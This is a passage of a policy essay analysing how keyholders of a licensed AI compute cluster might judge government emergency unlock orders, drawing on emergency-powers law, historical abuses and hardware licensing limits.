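The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) interpret the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that lets states suspend some rights when an emergency threatens the life of the nation. Under the principles, the state must justify its actions, and its own judgement of what the crisis requires is not conclusive. Each measure must address an actual or imminent danger, and fear of a potential one is not enough. If ordinary measures would work, the state may not use exceptional ones.

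Alivizatos and colleagues apply similar tests to emergency measures in general. A measure must help overcome the particular crisis, and the government should attach a report explaining its factual and legal grounds. In their view, a declaration without a specific time limit "should not be considered as lawful", even if the government promises to end it when the crisis is over. Hungary's first pandemic emergency would fail that test. They also say governments should not declare emergencies over threats no society can fully eradicate, such as common crime. A general rise in AI-assisted hacking would probably be such a threat, while an attack on a particular power grid would not.

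These standards support a presumption of suspicion because they require the government to give reasons. But they address states and do not give private keyholders a right to refuse. Many of the Siracusa Principles also concern suspended rights, and unlocking a cluster may not suspend anyone's rights. Alivizatos and colleagues partly address this problem by saying that necessity and proportionality also apply to emergency measures that do not affect rights.

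There is also a good argument against letting outsiders second-guess a government. The European Court of Human Rights found national authorities better placed than an international judge to decide whether an emergency exists, because of their contact with "the pressing needs of the moment" (ruling included in a Venice Commission collection of opinions and reports, 2020). Officials could make the same argument to a retired judge who holds a key. She would have a stronger case if she left that decision to them and asked whether the order fitted the emergency. Alivizatos and colleagues distinguish between declaring an emergency, activating a power and applying it, and they want governments to justify each step separately. An unlock order applies a power, so a keyholder can question it without disputing the declaration.

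### Six signs of abuse

Past emergencies suggest six signs that an order may serve a power grab. All of them can have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Case that supports it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The order has no link to the stated crisis | Hungary's government cited the war in Ukraine to block the liberalisation of Budapest's taxi fares | The link is secret |
| The order has no end date | The 1932 decree that put Papen in charge of Prussia had none | Nobody knows how long the crisis will last |
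| The government keeps renewing the emergency | Hungary's parliament extended the wartime emergency for years for almost identical reasons | The crisis continues, or renewal is routine, as with American sanctions |
| The justification changes | Hungary's government carried 37 pandemic decrees over into its wartime emergency | A second crisis has begun |
| The government postpones elections or suspends access to courts | India's government did both during the Emergency | Voting or holding hearings is temporarily dangerous |
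| The government replaces keyholders | Papen replaced the chief of Berlin's police, and Turkey's government transferred court-appointed trustees' powers to a state fund | A keyholder is ill, corrupt or working for the attacker |

Keyholders will usually see no renewals or changed justifications on the first night, so they will have to rely mainly on the other four signs.

An end date does little to limit emergency powers if it is too far away. Verfassungsblog (2020), a forum on constitutional law, criticises Sierra Leone for declaring a year-long pandemic emergency before anyone there had been affected. It also reports that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, cited the pandemic to suspend the courts, which postponed his own corruption trial. An epidemic can be a good reason to close courtrooms, so the same order may serve both a leader's self-interest and a real need.

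Postponing an election is similarly ambiguous. Edgell and colleagues did not count postponement during the pandemic as a danger to democracy in itself. Alivizatos and colleagues warn that a party that expects to lose has a motive to call a situation an emergency, and they suggest court review, a legal limit on the delay and perhaps a special majority. Keyholders should worry more when the governing party postpones a vote without the opposition's agreement.

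Some of these signs are also easier for a dishonest government to remove than others. It can add an end date in one sentence, so a date offers little reassurance. Replacing keyholders is much harder to explain away. Good Authority reports that Turkey's government fired more than 140,000 people under its emergency powers, which suggests how far a government may go to install loyal people.

Edgell and colleagues rated a whole country as high-risk if it seriously violated even one of their standards. Keyholders could similarly block any release if a keyholder has been replaced or the courts have been closed to challenges. If an order lacks an end date, they should only send it back for correction. If any single warning sign could block an order, keyholders would refuse too many honest requests.

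### How likely does a power grab have to be?

The signs help a keyholder estimate the chance of a power grab, but she also needs to know how high a chance would justify refusing. By the earlier formula, signing does less expected harm than refusing when p × G < (1 − p) × H, where p is the chance of a power grab, G the harm of aiding one and H the harm of refusing a genuine request. Adding p × H to both sides shows that she should comply only if

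p < H / (G + H)

If aiding a power grab would be 10 times as harmful as refusing a genuine request, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1 per cent. The earlier estimate of 7 per cent is below that, so she should sign. If it would be 20 times as harmful, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent, and she should refuse.

The 7 per cent figure is only a stand-in for the number she needs. It is based partly on Lührmann and Rooney's estimate and describes a whole year under an emergency, not a single order. A government may issue hundreds of emergency orders in such a year, and most will have nothing to do with a power grab. But an order to release one of the country's largest AI clusters is not a typical emergency order, and a leader planning a power grab would be unusually interested in issuing one.

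*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* offers another possible stand-in. It classifies 115 of 853 emergency declarations (13.5 per cent) as unlawful. Using that figure, she would refuse at both harm ratios. But a declaration can be unlawful because it broke a procedural rule, without serving a power grab, and lawful declarations can also do terrible damage. The study also found that autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did, so the rate for democracies alone is probably lower.

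The two harms are just as uncertain. Forethought gives reasons to think G is very large. It argues that a leader with loyal AI systems could replace even his closest allies and might stay in power indefinitely. H may be smaller than officials claim. *Emergencies* (2021) found that the more advantages a constitution gives the executive in an emergency, the more people die in natural disasters of the same severity. The researchers did not expect this result, and it may partly reflect other differences between countries. Keyholders still have a reason to ask how unlocking a cluster would save lives, rather than assume that it would.

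### The case for and against each rule

Treating emergency orders like any other order avoids reading too much into the use of emergency powers, which is only a weak sign of abuse. Most emergency orders are probably genuine, and keyholders would approve all of those without arguing about politics. Governments would also have no reason to disguise an emergency. But this approach relies on whether an order has the proper legal form, and the worst orders often did. The decree sent to Prussia's police chiefs had the president's signature, and India's Supreme Court ruled against the detainees.

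If keyholders presume that an emergency order is suspect, the government has to justify it, which is reasonable because the government has the information. An honest official responding to an attack should be able to name the legal power, describe the job and set an end date within an hour. Proving the attack is harder, because the evidence may be secret and the people who could confirm it may be busy keeping the electricity on. A dishonest official can also supply these details, so keyholders also need confirmation from someone the government does not control, such as a grid operator or a legislative committee with opposition members.

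Forbidding keyholders to approve any unlock order in an emergency might discourage threats. If everyone knows the rule in advance, officials gain less by frightening keyholders, who have nothing to decide under pressure. But people may die in a blackout that the cluster could have shortened. The rule might also fail at its main purpose. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency unlawfully where a second legislative chamber had to approve it. A demanding procedure may simply give governments more ways to break it, but a government facing certain refusal could similarly ignore the keyholders and try to take the machines.

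Limited release reduces the harm of both mistakes. The Venice Commission's benchmarks call for emergency powers to be limited in "duration, circumstance and scope". For a cluster, that would mean limits on time, purpose and amount. The next table sets H at 1 and assumes, for illustration, that a limited release would do a tenth of the harm of a full one in a power grab and 60 per cent of the good in a genuine emergency. The best option in each row is the one with the lowest number.

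| Chance of a power grab | G | Expected harm of full release | Expected harm of refusal | Expected harm of limited release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 10 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| 7% | 20 | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| 60% | 20 | 12.00 | 0.40 | 1.36 |

At 7 per cent, limited release is best at either harm ratio, so the keyholders would not need to agree on how bad a power grab would be. At 60 per cent, they should refuse even a limited release. The advantage of limited release also depends on the limits working. If a limited release did half the harm of a full one instead of a tenth, the expected harm in the second row would rise to 1.07, and refusal would be better.

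### What a chip can limit

Expiring chip licences could enforce some of these limits. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a chip could meter its operations, running time or energy, and Intel already sells licences that unlock certain functions on its chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a finite budget of operations, which a regulator could renew or withhold as risks changed.

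Chandra and colleagues also propose a useful protection against coercion, in which the chip enforces a ceiling that no licence can exceed. Officials could then threaten all seven keyholders and still not get more than the ceiling allows. Changing the ceiling would have to be harder than signing a licence, or officials would demand a higher ceiling first.

Suppose the limit is 5,000 of the cluster's 100,000 chips for 72 hours. At 40 per cent of full speed, those chips would perform about 5 × 10^23 operations, or about 0.5 per cent of the 2023 reporting threshold. That is far too little to train a new leading model, but it could be plenty to run many copies of an existing model that is good at hacking.

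Limits on a job's purpose are the hardest to enforce. Chandra and colleagues point out that hardware can record which model ran and how much compute it used, but not whether the result was harmful. People would have to monitor that. The keyholders could choose the model, forbid copying it off the cluster, and have the auditor watch the work. Petrie and colleagues suggest that some workloads, such as commonly run simulations, could be permanently allowed. Keyholders could approve drug-screening programs this way, so that an epidemic would not require an emergency vote. But Petrie and colleagues warn that states able to grant themselves permissions could undermine international rules. A domestic government with that ability could likewise bypass the keyholders.

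Repeated partial releases could add up to a full release. To prevent this, the rule could cap the annual total and apply Ackerman's idea of rising majorities by requiring five signatures for the first release and six for any renewal. Requiring all seven would offer more protection, because the government cannot compel the foreign institute, but it would also let any single keyholder block a release needed to defend a power grid.

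### Testing the four rules

Each historical row below describes a hypothetical case in which a government sent keyholders an unlock order resembling its real emergency orders. The test uses the definition by effect and assumes that the sender of the 11.40 p.m. message supplies the missing details when asked.

| Imagined unlock order | Better answer in hindsight | Ordinary treatment | Presumption of suspicion | Blanket refusal | Limited release |
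|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven keyholders, real attack | Release | Right | Right if confirmation arrives by 4 a.m. | Wrong | Mostly right |
| Seven keyholders, invented attack | Refuse | Wrong | Right if someone independent checks | Right | Wrong, but with less harm |
| Prussia, 1932: help the new commissioner run the police | Refuse | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong, but with less harm |
| India, 1975: help the police find "conspirators" | Refuse | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong, but with less harm |
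| Hungary, 2020: model the epidemic | Release | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Hungary, 2023: a job with no link to the war | Refuse | Wrong | Right | Right | Right, if keyholders check the purpose |
| Canada, 2022: trace protesters' money | Disputed | Releases | Probably releases | Refuses | Releases a small amount |
| DPA order, no declaration: find flaws in power-grid software | Release | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |

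The presumption of suspicion does best, though it looks better in hindsight than it would have at the time. In Prussia the street violence was real and the decree cited a valid power. The best grounds for suspicion were the missing end date and the removal of elected ministers. A keyholder who looked only for a link to the crisis might have signed. In India the government could not have shown its intelligence report on the first night, because the bureau delivered it sixteen days later.

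The Canadian order would probably have passed under the presumption, although courts later found the declaration unreasonable. A test designed to detect power grabs will miss some ordinary overreach. In the Canadian case, a limited release would at least have reduced the damage.

The result in the DPA row depends on how emergency powers are defined. If the definition covered only declared emergencies, all four rules would treat this order as ordinary and the keyholders would sign it. That would be right here, but they would also sign a dishonest order with the same paperwork.

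Half of the orders in the table are abusive, so counting rows would make ordinary treatment look worse than it is. If only 7 per cent of orders were abusive, ordinary treatment would give the right answer 93 times out of 100 and blanket refusal only 7 times. The case against ordinary treatment is that its few mistakes could be disastrous.

### A rule for the first night

The presumption of suspicion is weak when proof takes time, and a limited release could cover that time. The seven keyholders might agree on this procedure in advance:

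1. They reply at once, asking for the legal power, the nature of the attack, the job, the amount of compute and an end date.
2. If the grid operator or another outside body confirms that something is wrong, five keyholders may release 5,000 chips for 72 hours, for defensive work under the auditor's supervision.
3. They release more only after the government has answered every question and someone it does not control, such as a judge or a committee with opposition members, has seen the evidence.
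4. They release nothing if the government has replaced a keyholder outside the agreed procedure or closed the courts to challenges.
5. They obey stop orders, unless the order would cut off people outside the government who depend on the cluster or leave the government as the only one with advanced AI.

In a real attack, defenders would start with a twentieth of the cluster. That might be too little, but the keyholders could raise the limit if tests showed that defence needed more. In an invented crisis, the government would get three days of supervised computing and would have trouble answering the list of questions it was given.

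### Penalties, replacement and seizure

The procedure asks keyholders to delay or refuse orders that may be lawful. If it exists only in a contract, it cannot protect them from prosecution under laws such as the DPA. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes suspend an order within days, but a keyholder might have only hours. An agreement to pay the keyholders' legal costs would help, but it would not protect them from imprisonment.

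A statute would protect keyholders better. If Congress adopted the procedure and exempted keyholders who followed it in good faith from penalties, a president who demanded immediate signatures would be defying Congress. But Congress could repeal the statute, and a government with an obedient majority might do so on the day it declared an emergency.

Officials may find it easier to replace keyholders than to frighten them. Alivizatos and colleagues say that, in principle, nobody should amend a constitution during a state of emergency, and keyholder rules could be treated the same way. A change of keyholders or signing rules would take effect only after a long delay, say 90 days, and the old keys would keep working until then. The rules would also name substitutes in advance in case a keyholder died or became corrupt. The delay must be built into the hardware as well as the contract, because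 otherwise officials could order a technician to edit the list of keyholders.

The government may also not need this cluster. Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026 that other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, which left Anthropic isolated. A rule that covers only the most cautious company would mainly move the work to other companies.

None of the four rules can stop soldiers from seizing the building and having technicians run present-day chips. If the chips had a working off-switch, the keyholders' best response would be to stop signing and let the licence run out. Licences that last for days would give the government days of unrestricted use, but licences that last for hours could shut down a hospital's AI system during a network failure. Licensing groups of chips separately would ease this conflict, with longer licences for essential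 services and very short ones for the chips that could do the most harm.
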